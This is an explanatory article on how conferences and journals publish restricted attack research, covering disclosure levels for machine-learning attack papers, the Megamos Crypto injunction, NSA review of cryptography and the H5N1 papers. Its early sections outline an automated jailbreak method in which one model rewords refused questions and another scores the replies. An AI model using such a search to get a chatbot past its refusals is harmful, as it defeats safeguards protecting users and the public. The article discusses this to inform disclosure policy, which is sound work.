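# How peer-reviewed venues publish restricted attack research in machine learning

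## What an attack paper discloses and what reviewers need to see

An attack paper is a research paper whose main result is a way to make a system fail, leak information or cause harm. In machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data, the system is usually a trained model or a product built on one. Researchers have shown how to corrupt the data a model learns from, how to work out whether a particular person's records were in that data, and how to copy a model by sending it queries and recording its outputs. They have also shown how to get a chatbot to answer requests that its maker trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. They publish much of this work at conferences, which in computer science do the job that journals do in other fields. Other researchers review each submission, and the accepted papers go into a permanent record.

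Peer review depends on the methods section, which describes what the researchers did in enough detail for others to assess or repeat it. In an attack paper, that section can also serve as instructions for attackers. Some authors therefore withhold part of their work from the public, for a few months or permanently, which makes it restricted attack research. Hiding a detail from attackers normally means hiding it from honest readers too.

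### From submission to publication

Authors submit papers anonymously. The programme committee, a group of researchers, reviews them over the following weeks and recommends which to accept. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and says an ideally clear paper provides "enough information for an expert reader to reproduce its results". Reviewers mostly judge this by reading, because few have the time or computing power to rerun experiments.

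A reviewer who worries about possible harms can flag a paper for ethics review, which other people carry out. According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, they identify risks and recommend changes, but only the programme committee can accept or reject a paper. The committee does reject papers for gross ethical violations, but this is rare. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which cover papers on language processing, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. Under these guidelines, ethics reviewers do not assess scientific merit, so they may recommend cutting a passage that a scientific reviewer needed in order to believe the result.

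This process takes months. USENIX, an association of computer-systems researchers, has two submission rounds for its 2027 security conference. In the first, papers are due on 25 August 2026, early rejections go out on 6 October, authors answer their reviews during a week in November, decisions follow on 3 December, and final versions are due on 14 January 2027. USENIX will publish the papers soon afterwards unless the authors ask for an embargo, which delays the venue's publication of an accepted paper until a fixed date, in this case the conference's opening day, 11 August 2027. Even with an embargo, authors may post a preprint (a paper made public without, or before, peer review) while the committee is still reading, so an ethics reviewer may be assessing an attack that anyone can already download.

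After a paper is accepted, a separate committee evaluates its artifacts, which are the code, data, prompts, model weights or other material on which its results rest. The committee checks that the artifacts are available and, if the authors wish, that they work. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on availability unless the authors can justify an omission, and its evaluators keep what they receive confidential. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Accepted Artifacts* page uses separate badges for material that is permanently public, material that is complete and usable, and material that reproduces the paper's results. The website secartifacts, which collects such results, lists 114 evaluated artifacts for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, of which 112 were available, 97 functional and 70 reproduced.

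Older papers did far worse. Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from a decade of four leading security conferences. Only 44 per cent of the available artifacts ran, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), so roughly 18 per cent of the papers came with working code. A restricted paper's lack of usable code should be judged against this low rate among unrestricted papers.

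### Seven levels of detail

Suppose researchers write a paper reporting that their program got a commercial chatbot to answer 140 of 200 questions it otherwise refuses. The amount of detail in the paper determines what a reviewer can check and what a malicious reader can use.

A paper could disclose only its main claim, such as that a program can get a particular chatbot to answer 70 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Reviewers could then judge only whether the result would matter if it were true. An attacker would gain a little by learning that the chatbot is worth probing.

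The paper next describes its threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. USENIX asks machine-learning attack papers to describe the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is. If the attacker here is an ordinary customer with a paid account, a reviewer can catch a mismatch, such as experiments that relied on internal data no customer sees. Reviewers still have to take the figure of 140 on trust. Attackers also learn from the threat model whether they are in a position to try the attack.

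The general method is the first level of disclosure that lets reviewers judge the paper as science. One language model rewords each question, another scores the chatbot's reply, and the program keeps the rewordings that score well. Reviewers can compare this design with earlier work and look for faults. For example, if the researchers asked each plain question only once, nobody knows how many of the 140 the chatbot would have answered on a second try. A skilled attacker can also start rebuilding the program from the same description. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on language and image models, deliberately stops at this level and prints no harmful prompts, outputs or attack code.

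Full parameters include the chatbot version, the dates, the number of attempts per question and the rule for counting a success. They can change what the headline number means, because 70 per cent after five attempts is a different finding from 70 per cent after five thousand. With the parameters, an expert could in principle repeat the study, and a capable attacker can skip much of the trial and error. *LockForge* (2025), which describes a system for turning papers on chip protection into code, shows how much work the parameters save. Simply giving a language model the paper and asking for the program failed quickly on recent methods, partly because settings and test data were missing and the algorithm was scattered through the text. That obstacle has probably shrunk as models have improved.

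Sample inputs help reviewers judge whether the chatbot's replies were really harmful or merely looked so to an automatic scorer. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaks, gave this reason for printing a complete attack and response while putting placeholders in other examples. One weakness of samples as evidence is that authors choose them. Samples are also the first item on this list that someone with no skill can copy.

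Reviewers who have the full set of inputs don't have to rely on selected examples. With all 200 questions, the rewordings and the replies, they can recount the successes and dispute individual verdicts. This check is useful because verdicts can depend on very few people. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a single author marked the outputs for the human evaluation. However, the full set also gives attackers tested wordings that work until the company blocks them.

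Working code lets a reviewer try new questions or another chatbot, and find bugs that no prose description reveals. It also gives an attacker new wordings after the old ones stop working. But code matters less for checking results than one might expect. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from four decades and fully succeeded with two thirds. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recounts that the release of code made no significant difference to whether Raff succeeded.

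More detail does not always make a paper more dangerous. Both *REPRO* and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* release their code but withhold a collection of attacks. The second withholds it because using finished prompts "requires no technical skill or compute". This reasoning is sound but limited, since a reader with some skill and a budget can run the code and produce a new collection. The restriction therefore mostly stops the least capable readers.

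### Four devices for holding something back

Authors and journalists use "responsible disclosure" for several different practices. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) offers a useful way to distinguish them by what researchers release, when, and to whom.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with an agreed deadline. The eventual paper may still describe the attack in full. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice in computer security, where the finder makes a best effort to report the flaw to the vendor before publication so that the public announcement can come with a remedy.

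Redaction means publishing a paper with specified details removed, and it requires no contact with a vendor. Controlled access means giving the withheld material only to people whom the authors have vetted or who have accepted conditions. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots hold up over long conversations, uses both without coordinated disclosure. Its author left out the exact prompts, offered material to researchers on request, and notified no company because the general techniques were already in the literature. Who receives the withheld material affects whether others can check the results. *REPRO* offers its full collection to the vendors whose models it tested, which helps them fix those models but doesn't help independent researchers verify the numbers.

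Staged release means publishing parts of a work at different times, as researchers assess risks or make fixes. In the best-known example, OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the weights (the model's learned numbers) of the larger versions. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase, borrowed from computer security, was misleading because GPT-2 had no flaw for a vendor to fix. The worry was that people would believe machine-written text, and a delay reduces that risk only if someone uses the time to prepare.

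A paper can combine these devices. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a jailbreak paper, reports that its authors gave OpenAI full details in advance, removed harmful content from the published templates, and would share complete outputs for legitimate research.

### The arguments for openness and for restriction

Defenders need details, because a company told only the "70 per cent" figure cannot repair anything, and rival companies with similar products cannot test their own. Not all defenders are large companies. Lent and colleagues point out that most researchers in language-model security have limited resources and depend on shared code. They also cite a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This finding supports telling vendors first, but does not by itself support permanent secrecy.

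Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the scoring program in the chatbot study counted polite evasions as answers, outsiders might never find out, and the company could spend months on a flaw that barely exists. Withholding details can even make a result look more impressive than it is by making it sound dangerous. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2, and Whittlestone and Ovadya want institutions that stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

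Another argument is that others will find the flaw anyway. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* makes a similar point about its own attack, which anyone who can prompt the model can carry out.

Restricting attack research looks more justified when the flaw is slow to fix. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes jailbreaks of this sort as "inherently complex to fix", and its authors said they were delaying release for that reason. Their experience also shows how uncertain coordinated disclosure can be. They wrote to Anthropic's safety address in April 2026 and again in May, then tried individual researchers there, one of whom answered. The other main argument for restriction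 is that many people who would misuse a finished tool could never build one from a description.

Whether publishing an attack helps attackers or defenders more depends on the particular flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether each group would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether it can understand and apply that knowledge. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a solution once they know about the flaw, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

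Publication most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but unable to make it themselves. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups more, since a strong group can reconstruct it from the attack paper. Trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training.

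On this account, openness works well for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it to users, and attackers find plenty of such flaws on their own. Openness is harder to justify for physical locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings that had no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the system. Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI misuse nearer the locks because it exploits social habits. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is of limited help because an attacker can filter out whatever a detector catches. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases.

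Shevlane and Dafoe's paper applies less to attack papers than its title suggests. Its main examples are capable models that people might misuse, such as text generators, whereas an attack paper usually concerns a defect in somebody's product. The owner of a hosted chatbot can change it centrally, and Shevlane and Dafoe count central repair in favour of disclosure. Jailbreaks fit neither case neatly. A company can block a known wording quickly, but the underlying weakness may survive, and nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

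Their treatment of the "others will publish it" argument is also open to dispute. They exclude it and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a persuasive principle for a conference setting rules, but a single author can't decide for the whole field. If the method is already in several preprints, leaving it out of one more paper deprives reviewers of information without hindering attackers.

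The authors acknowledge two further limits. They weigh only security and leave out the scientific and social benefits of openness, so finding that publication harms security overall would not settle whether to publish. They also call the analysis preliminary, and it does not count the attacks that publication caused or prevented. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agrees that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but also treats this conclusion as tentative because so many factors affect the outcome.

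The framework is most useful for comparing forms of release. In the chatbot study, the company could block the 140 successful rewordings soon after receiving them, so it should get the whole list early, while the public gains little from having it. A sceptical reader most needs the parameters, which save a capable attacker some work but give an unskilled one nothing to run. Whether to release the search program is harder to decide, because it would find new rewordings after the company had blocked the old ones. That makes it useful both for testing the repair and for getting around it.

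## Cryptography: voluntary review by the NSA and a court-ordered redaction

Cryptographers were debating whether to publish dangerous research decades before the first attacks on chatbots. In the late 1970s, American officials feared that open research would help foreign governments hide their messages. A study group devised a voluntary system in which the NSA would review papers before publication, and authors could ignore its advice. In 2013, an English court barred three researchers from publishing parts of a paper about a chip that protects cars from theft.

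### The letter to the IEEE

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers the communications of foreign governments and protects those of the United States. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", one of the founding papers of modern encryption. The IEEE, an engineers' professional association, then planned a symposium at Cornell University for October 1977. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the programme included work by Hellman and two more of his students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle.

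Before the symposium, Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to the IEEE warning that the talks might expose the speakers and the IEEE itself to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency's director, Admiral Inman, denied any attempt to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

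Meyer's legal argument had some basis. American export rules covered technical data as well as equipment. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied these rules to research at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners who learned the information there might take it abroad.

The IEEE went ahead anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if anyone prosecuted them. The government took no action. The letter therefore kept nothing from the public, but some students lost the chance to present their own work because of it.

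### Secret patents and research grants

Officials had stronger powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught computer science there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reasons, no end date and no means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests against both orders, the government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

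The NSA also gained some influence over research funding. In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, agreed to send it cryptography proposals for comment. The NSF would not accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. He wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and the NSA suggested that the two men discuss funding with it instead. The dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times*. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the agency's involvement to the controls that physicists had faced since Los Alamos and biologists had faced since the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA.

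The NSF funded both researchers but attached a condition to Adleman's grant. He had to report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to outside colleagues for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

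The letter, the patent orders and the grant conditions did not give researchers a settled procedure. In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence urged Congress to clarify what role the government should have in public cryptography, but academics and the NSA worked out their own procedure first.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

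In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group sought a way to meet the NSA's concerns without unduly hampering research or breaching the constitutional protection of free speech.

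The NSA mainly worried that publication might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or to discover and repair weaknesses in their own. It also worried about American codes, which stayed in service for decades. According to Wallerstein, the agency was working on equipment that would remain in use until 2030, while some machines then in service dated from soon after the Second World War. A new theoretical result could shorten the life of such a machine by decades. But American businesses were starting to depend on electronic communications and needed good encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

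Most of these concerns were not about attack papers but about papers that showed how to build strong codes, because that knowledge would also protect the NSA's targets.

The group first considered requiring authors to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined it, before publication. It rejected compulsory review partly because its members could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. They had not sought or obtained security clearances, so they could not see classified evidence. They also thought researchers would cooperate more willingly with a voluntary scheme.

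*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) appeared in a computing journal. The group recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would choose the subjects covered after consulting the technical societies. It would return each manuscript promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even if the committee sided with the NSA, the author and the journal would both remain free to publish the paper unchanged.

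Davida was the only member of the group to reject the proposal, and he wrote a minority report against restraints of any kind. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the report to argue that controls were necessary. He had good reason to be wary, because he had recently received an unexplained secrecy order himself.

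By 1982, authors had submitted about 46 papers for review, according to Wallerstein. The NSA judged that two of them had implications for national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein does not report what the authors changed or whether they delayed publication. Fewer than 100 cryptography papers appeared each year, so 46 was a respectable number. But it is weak evidence of how the scheme would have handled a serious disagreement, because authors who expected one could choose not to take part.

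The NSA disliked the precedent and saw a danger in reviewing papers at the same time as the journals. Journal reviewers would already have copies by the time the agency replied, so the NSA might be unable to contain a "blockbuster" paper that reported a radical breakthrough.

Wallerstein's figures end in 1982, early in the trial. Because the scheme was voluntary, it could fade away without a formal decision as authors stopped sending papers. Its effect on security is also hard to establish. The review may have prevented harm if the two papers really did contain something dangerous, but only people with security clearances could have judged that, and most of the group that designed the scheme had chosen not to get them.

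Wallerstein was cautious about copying the arrangement elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and a single agency with the expertise to assess their work. Problem papers were also rare. By contrast, the largest machine learning conferences each receive thousands of submissions a year.

### A secret algorithm in a car key

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless it detects the right chip in the key. The car and the chip exchange coded messages to prove that they belong together. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used a secret algorithm called Megamos Crypto to encode these messages.

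Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, decided to test Megamos Crypto after local police told them that cars were sometimes disappearing and nobody could explain how. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015), the researchers write that the police strongly suspected thieves were using devices sold as diagnostic tools.

To get the algorithm, the researchers studied Tango Programmer, a product that cost about €1,000 and could make keys for cars with Megamos immobilisers. Its software contained the algorithm, which its makers had not published. A laboratory could have extracted the algorithm from the chip for about €50,000. These details come from an analysis of the court's decision by Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a professor of information security, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length.

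The researchers found three weaknesses. Two came from poor practice, namely weak secret keys and a careless way of updating them. The third was in the design of the algorithm itself, and explaining it meant printing the algorithm, which led to the lawsuit.

In November 2012 the researchers told EM Microelectronic, the Swiss company that made the chip, and offered to help find a remedy. They planned to publish nine months later, which was fairly generous for coordinated disclosure, since researchers customarily gave hardware makers six months and software makers six weeks. The programme committee of the 2013 USENIX Security Symposium accepted the paper.

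But the warning had gone only to EM, one company in a long supply chain. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reports that the French firm Thales had created the algorithm and licensed it to EM. EM sold its chips to Delphi, an American parts maker, which sold complete immobilisers to Volkswagen and other carmakers. EM was slow to react to the warning. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference, and went to court.

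### The injunction

Volkswagen could sue in England because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February. The defendants were the three authors and their two universities. According to *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a law-school commentary from York University, the company wanted a redacted version and the authors refused. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial.

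The legal claim was about confidential information. Volkswagen's side argued that the algorithm was a trade secret, that the makers of Tango Programmer had obtained it improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. The judge described the claim as "not even a very strong one", but he found that the software had a "clearly murky origin" and that the researchers had been reckless about where their information came from. He relied partly on the seller's website, which persuaded him that the sellers knew their product was likely to help criminals.

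The authors said they had assumed that the makers of Tango Programmer had lawfully taken the algorithm from a chip, but the judge rejected this explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the court had no evidence of how the software was developed. The website was weak evidence that the software contained a stolen trade secret, because a product may be useful to thieves without containing one.

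The judge then weighed the value of academic free speech against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He accepted that the authors were not to blame for Volkswagen discovering the problem late, but he thought responsible academics would have agreed to wait longer once they knew of the company's concern. He called the authors' appeals to responsible disclosure a "mantra" and a way of justifying what they had already decided to do.

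Carolina and Paterson argued that the judge had misunderstood "responsible disclosure". His definition required researchers to tell the manufacturer in advance but left out the deadline. Researchers usually set a publication date at the start and keep to it whatever the manufacturer does, because a company that can always get more time has little reason to hurry. This is a fair criticism of how the judge treated the researchers' conduct, but it doesn't fully answer his concern about car owners. Volkswagen could not update a chip in a key as easily as a software company updates a program, and it had received only weeks of warning. A court can also lift an injunction later, but it cannot undo the publication of an algorithm. If the judge gave substantial weight to the risk to cars, a short delay was the cautious choice.

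According to Dark Reading's *How To Hack A Porsche Research Muffled*, Radboud replied that the paper used publicly available information and that nobody could steal a car with it alone. The researchers added that a computer would need two days on average to break each immobiliser. That was only partly reassuring, because their 2015 paper also describes an attack that exploits careless key updates and took thirty minutes in total on real cars. The court case did not depend on that weakness.

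A stronger argument was that secrecy had already failed. Tango Programmer had been on sale since 2009. According to Carolina and Paterson, the court itself had accepted that the academics, or anyone else, could obtain the algorithm by other reasonably accessible means and publish it without permission. The injunction therefore protected a secret that a determined competitor or criminal gang could obtain by paying for a laboratory analysis.

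The authors would probably have done better in a Dutch court. In 2008 the chipmaker NXP sued Radboud researchers over a paper on flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in Dutch public-transport cards. The judge refused to stop publication, holding that freedom of expression covered the paper and that the researchers had handled disclosure carefully. The two cases were not identical, but Garcia's change of employer allowed Volkswagen to sue in a court that took a very different view. Carolina and Paterson feared that this would make foreign researchers reluctant to work with British colleagues.

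### What the authors and USENIX did

The University of Birmingham said it was "disappointed" but would respect the decision and defer publication (Satter, 2013). The order covered the authors, their institutions and anyone who helped them publish the key sections. The authors withdrew the paper from the conference proceedings. Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) called the ruling a blow to academic freedom and to progress in vehicle security.

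USENIX announced in *Fully supports authors of academic paper barred from publication* (2013) that Verdult would still give his talk and that anyone could later watch the recording for free. He spoke in August but could not discuss the flaw in the algorithm. USENIX also arranged a public discussion on academic freedom and responsibility, led by computer scientist Dan Wallach and EFF lawyer Kurt Opsahl.

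Somebody else could have published the same discovery while Verdult, Garcia and Ege were waiting, so they posted a short notice containing a cryptographic hash of their final paper. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. By releasing the original paper later, they could prove that they had written it by the summer of 2013. The hash could not prove that the paper was correct, and it would not match an edited version.

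### One sentence

Both universities contested the injunction. Their lawyers negotiated with Volkswagen's for a long time without result, according to the Dutch magazine *Computable*. The parties settled on a redaction themselves at an informal meeting in London in the autumn of 2014, where Volkswagen agreed to publication after someone proposed removing one sentence. The paper appeared on 11 August 2015, just over two years after the court issued the injunction, and the authors presented it in Washington the next day.

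The missing sentence described one component of the chip's calculations. Bart Jacobs, who led the Radboud research group, said that removing it made the whole algorithm harder to reconstruct but left the scientific content intact. Some journalists made the redaction sound more effective. Daily Sabah's *Millions of Volkswagen cars can be unlocked via hack* (2016), for example, reported that the missing detail would have allowed thieves to work out how to carry out an attack. Jacobs's description is more credible, because he was closely involved and the researchers had obtained the algorithm from a commercial product. Anyone skilled enough to use the complete algorithm could probably have done the same.

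His claim about the science is also mostly right. The programme committee accepted the full paper in 2013, so the later redaction did not weaken the original peer review. Readers can still follow the argument about why the design is weak, but they must recover the missing component before they can run the attack on the algorithm.

The published version also does not make the omission obvious. Its abstract still contains the promise to give the algorithm "in full detail". King and Henderson (2015), in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, introduced the paper with an account of the injunction but did not mention the missing sentence. A researcher who tried to rebuild the algorithm might waste days looking for their own mistake. A short note marking the gap would have prevented this without helping thieves.

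The two-year delay probably protected few car owners. The strongest point in its favour is that, as the authors understood by 2015, companies had taken measures against the two weaknesses that came from poor practice. They might have done so anyway, since EM had known about the problems since 2012. Fixing the flaw in the algorithm, however, required a complete redesign. The delay could help with new models, for which better chips cost less than a dollar more, but not with cars already on the road.

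Meanwhile, thieves could still buy the software that the researchers had bought, while owners could not read about the problem in detail or take precautions. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) described steps that knowledgeable users could take themselves against some of the attacks. Few drivers have the necessary equipment, so most lost little by not having this advice sooner, but locksmiths and garages might have offered the service. A firmer conclusion would need figures for thefts by this method before and after August 2015.

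The delay also harmed Volkswagen's reputation. Matthews (2015) presented the affair as a cover-up in *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw*. Jacobs regretted the time, money and effort both sides had spent, and warned that the experience would not encourage researchers to report flaws only to a manufacturer.

In August 2016, Garcia and other researchers published a separate weakness in Volkswagen's remote door locks, again at USENIX. This time they had told Volkswagen itself, in late 2015, and IEEE Spectrum reported that the company was taking steps to reduce the risk. One of the researchers, Timo Kasper, said they knew of at least ten additional widespread vulnerabilities in other brands and would keep them secret until the manufacturers had time to act.

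## Biology: withheld methods in the H5N1 influenza and botulinum toxin papers

Biologists who learn how a disease could become more dangerous have no manufacturer to warn, unlike researchers who break a car key and can alert the company that makes the chip. The nearest thing to a repair is a vaccine or an antitoxin, and the people who might develop one work in many laboratories and countries. If a journal withholds a method from the public, somebody has to find another way to get it to those people. In 2012 the American government could not do this for two influenza papers, and the journals published them in full. In 2013 a different journal left a gene sequence out of two papers on a botulinum toxin. Twenty months later, other scientists published evidence that the danger was smaller than the authors had thought.

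### Two influenza papers

The H5N1 influenza virus, or bird flu, spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor.

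Nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals until 2011, when two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

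The papers identified genetic changes that might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in poultry before it reached people. A capable reader could also learn from the papers how to make such a strain. The NIH did not realise this until the researchers had submitted their manuscripts, so the argument about secrecy began after the experiments had ended and the journals' reviewers had read the results.

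### The advice to omit the methods

The government passed both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In late 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), NIH described this advice as non-binding and said the government was working on secure access to the missing details for people with "a legitimate need".

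The board had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Its members explained the change in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought misuse could cause a catastrophe for which the world was unprepared, and that the public would get most of the benefit from the warning alone. This argument is persuasive for a health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccine, who only needs to know that the virus can adapt. Scientists who monitor poultry also need to know how it can adapt, so the board's advice depended on a system for giving them access to the withheld details.

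Henderson (2012), one of the board's eminent supporters, wrote in *The fight over flu* that an H5N1 virus able to spread like pandemic flu would resemble a biological weapon "unknown even in science fiction", and opposed publishing a blueprint for one.

The journals' editors reserved judgement. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal would probably comply if the government gave legitimate researchers a way to obtain the data. "I wouldn't call this censorship," he added, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. No system for giving researchers this access existed, and Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that both journals were waiting for details of how it would work.

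### Why nobody built the access system

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed what to do. The pause lasted a year.

An access system needed rules for who would qualify to see the papers, who would decide, where the details would be stored and what would happen to a recipient who leaked them. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, proposed that the WHO or a similar body set up a temporary committee to choose the recipients. It warned against leaving access decisions to national-security officials, because H5N1 was mainly a public-health problem. It also acknowledged that a permanent committee with binding powers would need every country's agreement and would take time.

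The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva that February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable" in this case, partly because many scattered laboratories needed the details and nobody knew how to supply them all while keeping the information confidential.

Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because both groups had used well-known techniques and knowledgeable scientists could work out what had been removed. This objection would apply even if the access system worked perfectly, but it concerns only experts. Redaction might still stop someone who could follow a procedure but not devise one, the sort of person Shevlane and Dafoe later placed in their "Goldilocks zone". The Geneva group consisted largely of influenza and public-health specialists, and security specialists might have given more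 weight to this benefit.

Restricting the influenza results could also have weakened the existing system for warning of pandemics. In 2011 the WHO's member states agreed to share samples of potentially pandemic viruses and to receive some of the benefits from research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of this agreement and sent fewer samples.

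The most awkward obstacle was export law, which limits the sending of weapons-related information abroad. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it freely. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that American and Dutch controls began to apply when Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to share their papers only with selected scientists. These controls made it harder to share the papers with any scientist abroad. Even the biosecurity board needed special licences from both governments before international experts could read the revised papers at its next meeting, and the experts had to return their paper copies.

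Accounts differ on whether officials had given up on selective sharing by then. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had described it as impossible for legal and security reasons. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says they were still looking for a mechanism. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, ultimately rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers.

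An access system might have been feasible with more time and money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government already vetted researchers who handled dangerous pathogens and controlled access to other sensitive documents. Officials had only a few months to turn this experience into an international system, while two authors and two journals waited. Their failure is good evidence that an access system has to exist before a journal needs it, but much weaker evidence that nobody could build one.

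### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority thought that neither paper would enable misuse in the near future. New evidence about the virus in nature had persuaded them that knowing the specific genetic changes could improve monitoring, and they worried that secrecy would harm international cooperation. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it less alarming than the board had first understood. Members also heard a classified security briefing, so outsiders cannot fully judge their reasoning.

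The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would soon enable misuse. They also doubted that it would quickly improve monitoring, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. In a later draft report, the board admitted that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

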